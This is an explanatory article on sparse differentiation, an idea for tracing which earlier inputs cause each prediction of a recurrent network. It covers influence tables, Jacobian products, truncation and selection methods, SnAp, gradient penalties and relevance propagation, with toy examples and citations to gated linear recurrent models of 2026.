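# Sparse differentiation: tracing which earlier inputs cause each prediction of a recurrent network

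## Recurrent networks and the influence of earlier inputs

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence, such as words, characters, sensor readings or letters of DNA, one item at a time. After each item, the network updates a list of numbers called its hidden state and uses it to compute a prediction. It carries only the hidden state from one step to the next. Researchers laid the foundations for these networks in the 1980s, and some large language models now use a newer kind in most of their layers.

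Suppose a network has read a thousand words of a document and predicts that the next word is "Geneva". Some of those words led to the prediction, though most of them probably had nothing to do with it. The network's wiring does not show which words mattered, because every word went into the same list of numbers. The idea of sparse differentiation is to identify, for every position in a sequence, the few earlier inputs that causally influence the prediction there. It is more an idea than an established technique, and it needs some groundwork on how an input travels through a recurrent network.

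### From an early input to a late prediction

At step t the network takes the current input, xₜ, and the hidden state from the step before, hₜ₋₁, and computes a new hidden state. A second function, the readout, turns that state into a prediction, yₜ:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) gives the simplest version of f. This function multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the old state by another, adds the two results and a constant, and squashes each number into a fixed range. The readout multiplies the state by a third matrix and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The weights are fixed after training and are the same at every step, so only the state changes as the network reads.

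Writing out three steps in full ("unrolling" the network) shows where the first input goes:

h₁ = f(h₀, x₁)

h₂ = f(h₁, x₂) = f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂)

h₃ = f(h₂, x₃) = f(f(f(h₀, x₁), x₂), x₃)

y₃ = g(h₃)

In the line for h₃, x₁ appears only in the innermost bracket, so it can affect the third prediction only through h₁, then h₂, then h₃. If changing x₁ leaves h₂ exactly the same, y₃ must also stay the same.

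The hidden state has a fixed length, however many inputs the network has read, but it can still hold information from very far back. Lipton and colleagues point out that even if each of N hidden units could only be on or off, the state could take 2ᴺ different values. Influence is hard to trace because the state mixes the contributions of different inputs. For example, a tiny network might have a single number as its hidden state, starting at zero. It adds each input to that number and predicts the current total. The state is 7 after inputs of 3 and 4, and also after 2 and 5, so the state alone can't be used to work out which inputs produced it.

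Contributions can also fade or grow from step to step. Lipton and colleagues use the example of a single recurrent unit that receives one input and then only zeros. Without the squashing, each step multiplies what remains by the same weight. A weight of 0.5 leaves less than a thousandth of the input after ten steps, while a weight of 1.1 makes it grow more than a hundredfold after fifty.

In a gated network, how long an input's influence lasts depends on what comes after it. The best-known gated network is long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Its forget gate, a later addition, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the stored content at each step. The network computes this number from the current input and the previous state, so an input's influence can last for hundreds of steps in one sentence and disappear at the next word in another.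 How much the first word influences the tenth prediction therefore has to be determined for each particular sequence.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate entry for every earlier position and draws on those entries directly, using attention weights to set each one's share. These weights do not prove that an entry influenced the prediction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount a 2019 debate over whether attention is enough to explain what happens inside a model.

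### Derivatives, interventions and the influence table

One of two basic ways to measure how much an input matters is to change it slightly and see how much the output changes. The derivative of an output with respect to an input is the rate of that change when the change in the input is tiny. For example, if raising x by 0.001 raises y by 0.003, the derivative is 3. In a language model, each input word is represented by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the prediction is a list of scores, one for each possible next word. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the derivatives between two such lists, with a row for each output number and a column for each input number. The Jacobian between an early input and a late prediction is a product of Jacobians, one for each link in the chain of states that connects them.

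The other way is to intervene, which means replacing one input with a chosen value, leaving the rest of the sequence unchanged, and rerunning the network. If the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change, provided the network has no randomness in it. The result applies only to that particular replacement. Swapping "Geneva" for "Zurich" may leave a prediction unchanged even if swapping it for "banana" would change it.

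An influence table records how much each earlier input in a sequence affects each later prediction, with one entry for each pair. The current input counts as earlier because the network reads it before it predicts.

The running-total network is small enough to fill one in by hand. Give it the sequence 3, 4, reset, 5. Its predictions are 3, 7, 0 and 5. Now set each input in turn to 0, rerun, and subtract the new prediction from the original one:

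| Input set to 0 | Prediction 1 (was 3) | Prediction 2 (was 7) | Prediction 3 (was 0) | Prediction 4 (was 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input 1: 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2: 4 | – | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3: reset | – | – | −7 | −7 |
| Input 4: 5 | – | – | – | 5 |

Each column shows which inputs one prediction depends on. The dashes mark inputs that arrive after the prediction and so cannot affect it. The second prediction depends on the 3 and the 4. The fourth depends on the 5 and the reset, and no longer on the first two inputs.

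A reset adds nothing to the total, but without it the last prediction would have been 12 instead of 5. Its entry in that column is therefore −7, the largest in magnitude. The 7 is the sum of the two numbers that the reset wiped out. If the sequence had begun 0, 0, the whole reset row would be zero, even with the same network and the same reset in the same place. The entries in a column need not add up to the prediction. In the last column, −7 and 5 add up to −2, while the prediction is 5.

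If the table showed derivatives instead, each 3, 4 and 5 would become a 1, because increasing the input by one unit increases the output by one unit. The reset row would have no entries, because a reset can't be made slightly smaller. A language model avoids this second problem by first turning every token (a word or piece of a word) into numbers, though a point halfway between two tokens may not correspond to anything the model ever reads.

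### The recurrent models of 2026

Transformers replaced recurrent networks in most language work after 2017, but recurrent networks have returned because they need less memory and time to process long texts. A transformer's store of earlier positions grows with the text. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) explain in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that a recurrent state of fixed size needs constant memory during generation, and that processing time grows only in proportion to the text's length.

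The most important designs here are gated linear recurrences, and the running total is a very small example of one. In a real layer, the state is a grid of numbers instead of a single total, and the gates can shrink its contents by any fraction, whereas the reset could only erase them. Each token determines its own gates and then adds its own contribution, called its write. The recurrence is linear because, once the gates are fixed, the old state is only multiplied and added to.

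If the same tokens run through such a layer from two different starting states, both runs receive the same writes. The writes cancel when one state is subtracted from the other, so the difference between the states is only multiplied at each step. In the toy network, totals of 3 and 0 become 7 and 4 after the next input, and the difference stays 3 until the reset multiplies it by zero. One can therefore follow a single contribution through the layer without tracking what later tokens add. *FlashQLA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation to speed up computation.

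However, language models do not meet the condition that the gates stay fixed. They stack dozens of layers, each with its own state, and each layer's output feeds the next. Replacing an early token changes the higher layers' inputs at later positions, and so changes their gates.

Several versions are in use. Mamba-2 (2024) lets old content decay and adds new content. RWKV-7 (2025) belongs to a line of fully recurrent language models. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as building on Mamba-2. Before writing a token's content to a location in the state, Gated DeltaNet also removes part of what is already there. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) presents it alongside Kimi Delta Attention, a related design in which different parts of the state decay at different rates.

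Many of the large models are hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention. According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, and the 9-billion-parameter version has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. Lin and colleagues trace the use of Gated DeltaNet from Qwen3-Next to the Qwen3.8 series, which includes a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with Kimi Delta Attention as one of its main components. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) judged it the largest model with downloadable weights at that point, and essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. K3's October successor, K3.1 Pro, presumably has the same recurrent layers, since Moonshot did no new pretraining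 for it, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

On 30 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI released five much smaller models of the same type for research, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. According to the institute's *Introducing Olmicro*, 80% of their layers are Gated DeltaNet and 20% are full attention. The release includes the training data and 1,707 checkpoints, so anyone could test a method for tracing influence at different stages of training.

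The argument from unrolling applies only partly to hybrid models, which combine recurrent and attention layers. Within a recurrent layer, an early token still reaches a later position only through the chain of states. But the attention layers provide a second route, so a token that has faded from every recurrent state may still affect a prediction. The influence table is still valid because interventions measure a token's total effect across all paths, but the recurrent states alone would explain only part of the table.

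The tables are also very large, with one entry for each of the T(T+1)/2 pairs in a sequence of T items. That is 10 entries for the toy example and about half a trillion for the million tokens that K3 can process at once. A person can read a table that large only if almost all its entries are zero.

Lin and colleagues measured how many tokens it takes for the gates alone to shrink old content to less than about 1/22,000 of its original size. They measured this for individual heads, the parallel units within a layer that each keep a separate state. On sequences of 32,000 tokens, it took fewer than 8,000 tokens for 66.9% of the heads in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model and 80.7% of those in the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. The exact number for a head varied with the text, but each head had a characteristic range.

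Most heads therefore lose much of the distant past. But any prediction might still draw on thousands of recent tokens, and a sizeable minority of heads retain content for longer, so decay alone does not reduce a column to a few entries.

Barez and colleagues mention earlier work on the insides of recurrent networks, including Elman's 1991 analysis of how hidden states move as a network reads a sentence, efforts in the 1990s to extract simple rule-following machines from trained networks, and the discovery in the mid-2010s of single units that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. These studies are about what a hidden state contains. A unit that tracks quotation marks may play no part in a given prediction, and finding such a unit does not show which input set its value.

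Most of the tools interpretability researchers have built since then are for transformers. Some, such as methods for editing a stored fact, have carried over to Mamba and RWKV with varying success. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list several questions about these models that the transformer work has not addressed, including "how causal effects can be traced across state updates".

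## What sparse differentiation means

In print, "sparse differentiation" refers to a numerical technique for computing large derivative matrices quickly. *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) traces the literature on that technique back about fifty years. No published method for explaining recurrent networks goes by this name.

"Sparse differentiation" could refer to at least three procedures for explaining predictions. Each takes a trained network, a sequence and a position t, and returns a list Sₜ of earlier inputs, which fills one column of the influence table. One procedure lists the inputs with nonzero derivatives, another lists those with larger derivatives than most, and the third lists a small group of inputs that reproduces the prediction by itself.

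### Exact zeros

The most literal reading is to compute the derivative of the prediction with respect to every earlier input and list the inputs whose derivative is not zero:

Sₜ = { s ≤ t : ∂yₜ/∂xₛ ≠ 0 }

An input made up of many numbers goes on the list if any entry of its Jacobian is nonzero, so the user doesn't have to set a threshold.

For some networks the lists are short. For example, a network might store the largest number it has read so far and predict that number, so that hₜ = max(hₜ₋₁, xₜ). After reading 2, 5 and 3, it predicts 5. Raising the 5 slightly raises the prediction by the same amount, but slightly changing the 2 or the 3 has no effect. The derivatives are therefore 0, 1 and 0, so the list contains only the 5. Hill and Dalle call this local sparsity, because the input values determine which derivatives are zero. They point out that ReLU, a common building block of neural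 networks that turns negative numbers into zero, has the same property.

The classic recurrent network squashes its state with the function tanh instead:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

The Jacobian of one step is then

∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ = diag(1 − hₜ²) W

which means that each row of the weight matrix W is multiplied by 1 − h² for the unit in question. Since tanh approaches −1 and 1 but never reaches them, this factor is always above zero. In a dense network, where every unit feeds every other, W has no zeros either. A product of such matrices can contain a zero only if positive and negative terms happen to cancel exactly. Shalev-Merin (2026), in *Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning*, found the recurrent Jacobian of small tanh networks to be full-rank, so it does not reduce any direction of change to nothing.

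An entry can represent a negligible effect. Suppose a single unit has a recurrent weight of 0.8 and the inputs hold its state at 0.5. Each step multiplies the derivative by 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. After 50 steps, about eight trillionths of it remain, which is tiny but not zero. At the thousandth word of a document, this definition would therefore normally return all thousand words. A computer may round a tiny derivative to zero, but that zero would come from the number format, not the network.

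Gates do not usually help, because trained gates, unlike the reset in the running-total network, typically come from a function that gets close to zero without reaching it.

### Truncation

If almost every derivative is nonzero, one can keep only the largest. Let a(t,s) be the size of the derivative of prediction t with respect to input s, for example the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Truncation at the end means

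Sₜ = the k positions s ≤ t with the largest a(t,s)

The scores take little computation. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes how to calculate them for transformers. A full Jacobian takes one backward pass, from the prediction back towards the inputs, for every number in the model's final hidden vector. But for a single property of the prediction, such as the score of a particular word, one backward pass gives an influence score for every earlier token. Truncation would then discard all but k of the influence scores.

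Someone has to choose k, the number of inputs to list. With k = 5, the list contains five inputs even if the prediction depends on only one word, and it omits the sixth-ranked input even if that input's derivative is nearly as large as the fifth's. A relative threshold, such as keeping every input whose derivative is at least a tenth of the largest, would let the length of the list vary.

The other option is to cut at every backward step. The backward pass carries a list of numbers g, one for each hidden unit, giving the derivative of the prediction with respect to that unit. Going from step r back to step r − 1, the procedure would compute

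gᵣ₋₁ = Topₖ( gᵣ · ∂hᵣ/∂hᵣ₋₁ )

where Topₖ keeps the k largest numbers, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. At most k units then carry the influence at any step, so a person could follow its route from unit to unit. But this limits the number of hidden units, not the number of inputs. In a dense network, even a single surviving unit receives something from the input at its own step. Every earlier input would therefore still get an entry, and the user would need another cut at the end to shorten the list.

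Repeated cuts also compound the losses. If each cut keeps 90% of the influence that reaches it, about 12% (0.9²⁰) remains after 20 steps. The table shows the results for other distances and gentler cuts.

| Kept at each step | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

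These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any network. They assume that the influence a cut removes would have travelled onwards just as well as the influence it keeps. In a real network, some of the removed influence might have faded anyway, or positive and negative parts might have cancelled.

### Selection

Selection does without derivatives. It keeps a group of inputs, replaces all the others with a baseline, reruns the network and checks whether the prediction has survived. Let yₜ(S) stand for the prediction when only the inputs in S keep their values. Then

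Sₜ = the smallest set S of positions up to t such that d( yₜ(S), yₜ ) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between two predictions, and ε is the largest distance the user will tolerate. Any set that passes the test is a sufficient set.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives a very similar definition for predictive models in general. It draws the missing inputs at random from a reference distribution, instead of using one fixed baseline, and averages the resulting predictions. A set of inputs is ε-sufficient if this average is within ε of the original prediction.

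Other work uses looser tests. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) requires only that the model's classification stay the same with high probability. *What made you do this?* (2018) requires the model's score to stay above a chosen threshold. For a language model about to write "Geneva", one could look for inputs that preserve the probability of every possible next word, keep "Geneva" the most likely next word, or keep its probability above one half. A set of inputs that passes one of these tests may fail another.

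The definition has to ask for the smallest set because, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* notes, the complete input always suffices.

The result can depend heavily on the baseline. In the running-total example, the sequence was 3, 4, reset, 5, and the fourth prediction was 5. With a baseline of 0, the final 5 is sufficient on its own, because the network reads 0, 0, 0, 5 and predicts 5. The reset has a large entry in the influence table but is not in the set, because the inputs before it are already 0. With a baseline of 1, keeping only the final 5 gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8, so the smallest sufficient set contains both the reset and the 5.

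Which inputs a prediction needs also depends on the tolerance, ε. With a baseline of 0, the second prediction, 7, needs both the 3 and the 4 if ε is 0, but only the 4 if ε is 3.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "smallest". A sufficient set is cardinally minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer members. It is subset-minimal, a weaker condition, if no smaller part of it suffices. Suppose the running-total network reads 3, 2, 5 and −5 and predicts 5. With a baseline of 0, the inputs 3 and 2 form a subset-minimal set, since neither suffices alone. But the input 5 suffices by itself, so {5} is the only cardinally minimal set. The formula above requires cardinal minimality.

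*The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) argues that one prediction can have several correct explanations of this kind. For example, if the network that remembers the largest number reads 5, 2 and 5, either 5 is enough to produce the prediction, so removing just one of them changes nothing. A working version would need a rule for choosing between these explanations, or would have to report them all.

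*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard for general models, meaning that nobody knows an efficient procedure that always succeeds. With a thousand inputs, there are about 166 million possible groups of three for each prediction. Practical methods take shortcuts. The algorithm in *What made you do this?* masks inputs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the score highest, while greedy rationalization adds them one at a time.

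Selection also shows only which inputs are in the set. A full influence table would need a number for each selected input, such as how much the prediction changes when only that input is removed from the set.

### Automatic sparse differentiation

Sparse differentiation has a different purpose from automatic sparse differentiation, an established technique that computes an ordinary Jacobian in fewer passes when most of its entries must be zero. ICLR Blogposts' *An Illustrated Guide to Automatic Sparse Differentiation* divides that technique into four steps: finding the pattern of zeros, colouring, computing several columns together, and separating them again.

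A small example shows how the colouring works. Suppose a function has four inputs and three outputs, with this Jacobian:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| y₁ | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| y₃ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program has the positions of the zeros but not the other values. Finding those values ordinarily takes four passes, one for each input. But x₁ and x₂ never affect the same output, so they can share a colour, and so can x₃ and x₄. One pass for x₁ and x₂ together returns 2, 3 and 6. Given the pattern of zeros, the 2 and the 6 must belong to x₁ and the 3 to x₂. A second pass, for x₃ and x₄, returns 5, 4 and 1, which completes the table. The inputs x₁ and x₃ could not share a colour because both affect y₁, and a joint pass would return only the sum of their values, 7, for that output.

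Curtis, Powell and Reid suggested this trick in 1974, and it can save a lot of work on large problems. One of Hill and Dalle's test problems, a simulated chemical reaction, has 73,728 inputs but needs only 10 colours.

To find the pattern, a program follows the calculation and records which inputs each intermediate result could depend on. Addition and multiplication combine the records of their two arguments. A function whose derivative is always zero, such as the sign function, passes on an empty record. The ICLR guide uses the example of a function with outputs x₁x₂ + sgn(x₃) and sgn(x₃) · x₄/2. The program records inputs 1 and 2 for the first output and input 4 for the second. Input 3 appears in neither record, although changing it from 1 to −1 would change the first output and, unless x₄ is zero, the second as well.

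Sparse differentiation saves no time on a dense tanh network, because the last prediction depends on every input and so no two inputs can share a colour. Where it does save time, it returns the same Jacobian as the slower calculation. It uses zeros already in the Jacobian and does not make a dense influence table easier to read.

### The sparse n-step approximation

The sparse n-step approximation, or SnAp, makes training cheaper. Menick, Elsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Sparse Approximation for Real Time Recurrent Learning*, designed it for a training method that can update a network's weights after every item, without storing the whole history of states. That method keeps track of the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every weight:

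Jₜ = Iₜ + Dₜ Jₜ₋₁

Iₜ is the direct effect of the weights at the current step, and Dₜ carries earlier effects forward. For a simple network with 1,000 hidden units, Menick and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes roughly a million times as much computation as running the network. SnAp reduces the computation by keeping an entry of Jₜ only if the weight can affect the unit within n steps, and setting all other entries to zero. In a dense network, every weight can affect every unit within two steps, so only n = 1 reduces the computation.

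Menick and colleagues call Jₜ the influence matrix, but it differs from an influence table because its columns stand for weights rather than inputs. Each entry combines a weight's effects over the whole sequence, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular earlier word. SnAp also uses the network's wiring to choose which entries to keep, so it would keep the same ones for every sequence. Menick and colleagues mention an alternative closer to truncation, in which the full product is computed at each step and only the k largest values are kept. This would be more accurate but require more computation.

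On a language-modelling task, SnAp trained a network with three-quarters of its weights set to zero about as well as the standard method did. But in a small network, Menick and colleagues found that the entries SnAp discarded were not always small, and that the approximation tended to worsen during training. So successful training does not show that the discarded influences were negligible.

In Shalev-Merin's experiments, a network of 64 units had to keep predicting a sine wave after its frequency changed. Each unit received derivative information from only four units at each step instead of all 64. The average error after the change was 0.23 with no derivative information, 0.0015 with information from four units and 0.0006 with information from all 64. On a logarithmic scale, using four units achieved 84% of the error reduction from using all 64. Choosing the strongest connections worked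 no better than choosing the weakest.

This helps training, which needs only a rough idea of which way to adjust the weights, but it makes the paths kept after a cut less promising as an explanation of a prediction. If almost any four paths work, good performance is no reason to think that those four carried most of the influence. The result may not extend to attention layers. In a small vision transformer, passing derivatives through the most important half of the attention heads recovered 95% of the benefit on average, compared with 71% for the least important half.

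Approximations like SnAp are still used. *A Truly Sparse and General Implementation of Gradient-Based Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) uses related approximations for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. *Sparse Attentive Backtracking* (2018), another training method with a similar name, is designed for learning from events far back in a sequence.

### Penalties on input gradients

It is also possible to train a network so that its derivatives are sparse from the start. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, in *The Neural LASSO* (2017), added an L1 penalty, which is a charge proportional to the sum of absolute values, to the derivatives with respect to the inputs. In simplified form, training minimises

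prediction error + λ · Σ |∂c/∂xᵢ|

where c measures how certain the network is of its answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can reduce the total by relying on fewer inputs, as long as its predictions do not suffer too much.

Ross and colleagues counted an input as relevant if its derivative was at least a tenth of the largest one for that example. In a task predicting deaths among sepsis patients, the penalty reduced the average number of relevant inputs from 35 to 20, out of 47. Accuracy rose from 0.708 to 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a task sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the average number of relevant inputs fell from 4,167 to 35, but accuracy also fell, from 0.900 to 0.820.

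Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, applied a similar penalty to forecasts of several time series at once. Their Jacobian has an entry for the effect of each variable, at each earlier time step, on each forecast, so it is close to an influence table that training has made sparse. They mostly used networks without recurrence, though they say the approach also works with LSTMs. They wanted to learn which variables in the data help predict which others, a relationship known as Granger causality. The forecasting model was a means to that end, so they could shape it as they liked.

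Someone who wants to understand an existing model does not have that freedom. Ross and colleagues state that they propose a change to the network, not a new explanation method. The penalised network may reach the same answers from different inputs, and its short lists would then be wrong for the original. The same concern applies to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which trains new transformers with sparse weights to make their internal workings easier to understand.

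### The argument for the idea

The case for sparse differentiation rests on three premises:

1. Each prediction depends on only a few earlier inputs.
2. A method can find those inputs.
3. Knowing them across many sequences reveals the computation that the network performs.

In terms of selection, the first premise is that at most positions some small set of inputs keeps the prediction within a small tolerance. The set must be small in absolute terms, because one per cent of the inputs would be ten words in a passage of a thousand but ten thousand in a text of a million.

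For the premise about finding the inputs to hold, the method would have to return the inputs that the original network used on that sequence, and do so without testing millions of combinations for every prediction.

The last premise is that researchers can infer a general rule from many individual predictions and their lists. Suppose a researcher does not know how the running-total network works and has only its predictions and lists for a thousand sequences, made with a baseline of 1. Once a sequence contains a reset, nearly every list consists of the latest reset and the numbers after it, and the prediction is the sum of those numbers. The researcher could conclude that the network adds up the numbers since the last reset. The hope is that the lists for a trained language model would show similar patterns, from which researchers could work out what the model computes.

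## How it differs from gradients

A gradient is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs. Each derivative only describes how a prediction responds to tiny changes in an input, whereas sparse differentiation is meant to find the inputs the prediction depends on. An input can be essential to a prediction and still have a derivative close to zero, or have a large derivative without carrying any useful information. Gradients are still the obvious first tool for filling an influence table, because neural network training software computes them automatically.

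### The product of Jacobians

The chain rule of calculus turns the chain of states into a product of Jacobians. For an input two steps back:

∂yₜ/∂xₜ₋₂ = ∂yₜ/∂hₜ · ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ · ∂hₜ₋₁/∂hₜ₋₂ · ∂hₜ₋₂/∂xₜ₋₂

The rightmost factor describes how the input changes the state at its own step. The two in the middle carry that change forward, and the leftmost converts it into a change in the prediction. An input s steps back has s middle factors. With Fᵣ standing for ∂hᵣ/∂hᵣ₋₁, the general formula is

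∂yₜ/∂xₜ₋ₛ = ∂yₜ/∂hₜ · Fₜ Fₜ₋₁ ··· Fₜ₋ₛ₊₁ · ∂hₜ₋ₛ/∂xₜ₋ₛ

These factors are especially simple in a network that uses ReLU instead of tanh:

hᵣ = ReLU(W hᵣ₋₁ + U xᵣ + b)

The derivative of ReLU is 1 for an active unit, whose total is positive, and 0 for an inactive one, whose total is negative. This gives

Fᵣ = Dᵣ W

where Dᵣ is a mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Multiplying by the mask sets the inactive units' rows of W to zero and leaves the other rows unchanged.

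Suppose a network has two units and W = [0.8, 0.3; −0.5, 0.6], where the semicolon separates the rows. If both units are active at one step, the factor for that step is W. If only the first unit is active at the next step, the factor for that step is [0.8, 0.3; 0, 0]. The product of the two factors is [0.49, 0.42; 0, 0], so raising the first unit by 0.1 raises its value two steps later by 0.049.

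The derivative gives the exact effect of a change to the inputs, however large, as long as no unit switches on or off. All the input sequences that produce the same pattern of active units form a region, and within it the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers and adds constants. But 100 units running for 50 steps can switch at 5,000 points, and a change that switches even one unit at one step moves the input sequence into another region, where the derivative is different.

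The masks rarely shorten the list of inputs with nonzero derivatives. Even if half the units in a dense network are inactive at every step, influence still passes through the other half. An early input has a zero derivative only if every unit is inactive at some later step, or if the input's positive and negative effects cancel.

### How influence fades with distance

If each step multiplies an input's influence by 0.8, only 0.1% of it remains after 30 steps. An input from 30 steps ago that determined the answer may then have a smaller derivative than a meaningless input that has just arrived.

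*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that derivatives fade in this way in a single layer of many gated linear recurrences, including Mamba. If every gate value lies between 0 and 1, the derivative shrinks at least exponentially with distance. The rate depends on the largest gate value, so the decay can be slow if that value is close to 1. The proof also assumes that the gates multiply each number in the state separately, which they don't in Gated DeltaNet.

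Wang and colleagues measured these derivatives in Mamba models of several sizes and found that they shrank roughly exponentially with distance. This happened both before and during training, so the decay comes at least partly from the models' design.

They also tested whether early inputs really mattered less. They had several networks read small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and classify each image at the end. Random noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, close to chance for ten classes. The same noise in the first 32 pixels cut it only to 66%. A transformer's accuracy fell from 58% to 54% with noise at the end and to 45% with noise at the beginning. In this case, Mamba's small derivatives for early inputs fairly reflected how little the network used them.

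### From sensitivity to relevance

Alex Graves's book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* uses derivatives to study recurrent networks. His sequential Jacobian records the derivative of each output at each time with respect to each input at each time. A program calculates one slice of it by choosing a single output at a single time, setting the starting derivative for every other output to zero, and running the ordinary backward pass down to the inputs. In one example, a network that reads pen strokes both forwards and backwards had large derivatives for about 100 steps on either side of the output.

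Graves warned that sensitivity is not the same as importance. A derivative can be very large for an input that doesn't help the network tell examples apart, such as a corner pixel with the same colour in every training image, or the silence at the start of a set of recordings. This happens because the training data contains no changes in that input. Derivatives also tend to be larger for inputs that vary less, since the network adjusts to smaller differences in them.

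Layer-wise relevance propagation avoids some of these problems by dividing up the prediction instead of measuring its sensitivity. It passes the score for one answer backwards through the network, giving each source a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit's value of 10 is the sum of 6 and 4, the two sources receive 60% and 40% of the unit's relevance. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to LSTMs, where some units multiply a signal by a gate. Its rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. MambaLRP later adapted relevance propagation to Mamba.

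Arras and colleagues compared relevance propagation, their method, with squared derivatives on an LSTM that rated film reviews. They used each method to rank all the words in 2,210 test sentences by how much they counted towards "very positive". The top words for squared derivatives included "broken-down", "execution" and "lackadaisical", while relevance propagation put "funnier", "charm" and "polished" near the top. Squared derivatives can't be negative, so they can't separate words that support an answer from words that count against it.

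Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, split the score for an answer into one part for each word. Each part is what the word added to the state, multiplied by every later forgetting factor and then by the readout weights:

score = Σₛ w · ( uₛ ⊙ αₛ₊₁ ⊙ ··· ⊙ αₜ )

Here uₛ is the addition at word s, each α is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, w holds the readout weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The split is exact for the gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and approximate for the LSTM. It needs only one forward pass, which computes all the required values.

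However, the formula treats the forgetting factors as fixed, even though earlier words helped set them. In the running-total example, with the sequence 3, 4, reset, 5, it divides the final prediction of 5 into 0, 0, 0 and 5. The parts add up to the prediction, but the formula assigns 0 to the reset, although the prediction depends on it.

The relevance rule for gates has the same weakness. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward in a game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the gate that let it count coins. The 2017 rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. Rules that sent part of the relevance through the gate did detect the moneybag. But in a test on film reviews with a standard LSTM,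 those rules identified influential words hardly better than chance.

### Vanishing saliency

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues tested whether an LSTM's derivatives point to the inputs that matter in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). They measured each input's importance by the size of its derivative, known as its saliency. They generated sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features per step. In a block of steps and features, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Only that block could help a network tell the classes apart, so a good saliency map would highlight it.

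They placed the block early, in the middle or late, and scored from 0 to 1 how much the saliency map overlapped with the sequence's values. They also tested a modified LSTM, which receives a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far at each step instead of only the current one. The mixture gives the derivative a direct route from the prediction to every input.

| Steps containing the block | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Modified LSTM accuracy | Modified LSTM overlap |
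|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against saliency. An LSTM with 53.4% accuracy was barely better than guessing, so it had not learned to use the block. A saliency map that left out the block was therefore correct. The middle row is stronger evidence, because the LSTM was right almost every time and the overlap was still zero to three decimal places. The modified LSTM's scores are also low. The overlap formula compares the sizes of the numbers as well as their positions, so small derivatives in the right places also score badly.

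A test on brain scans avoids that problem. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a period of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the inputs that the ordinary LSTM's saliency ranked in the top tenth came from that period. Removing that top tenth reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the inputs that the modified network's saliency ranked highest reduced the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the modified network's derivatives were better than the LSTM's own at identifying the inputs the LSTM relied on.

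Ismail and colleagues attribute the bias towards late steps to the forget gate, which repeatedly multiplies older contributions. Their remedy, like penalties on gradients, requires training a different network. That network must also keep all its earlier inputs, so it loses the main advantage of a recurrent state.

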